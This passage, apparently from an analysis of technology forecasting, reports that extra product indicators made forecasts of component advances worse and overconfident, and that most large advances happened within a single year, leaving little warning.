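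The extra indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years tested. They also made the model overconfident, with an advance following only 11 per cent of the time when the forecast probability was 20 to 30 per cent. The indicators described products already on sale rather than research in progress, and some of the early forecasts had very little data behind them, so better indicators might have been more useful. Still, these indicators failed to give advance warning, although it is easy to find measures that seem as if they should.

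Advances in components were also mostly over by the time they were visible. In a closer study of 29 measures, 78 per cent of large advances lasted only one year. On average, about 79 per cent of the improvement in the three years from the start of an advance came in the first year. An indicator that moves only when better products go on sale would therefore give little warning of such advances.
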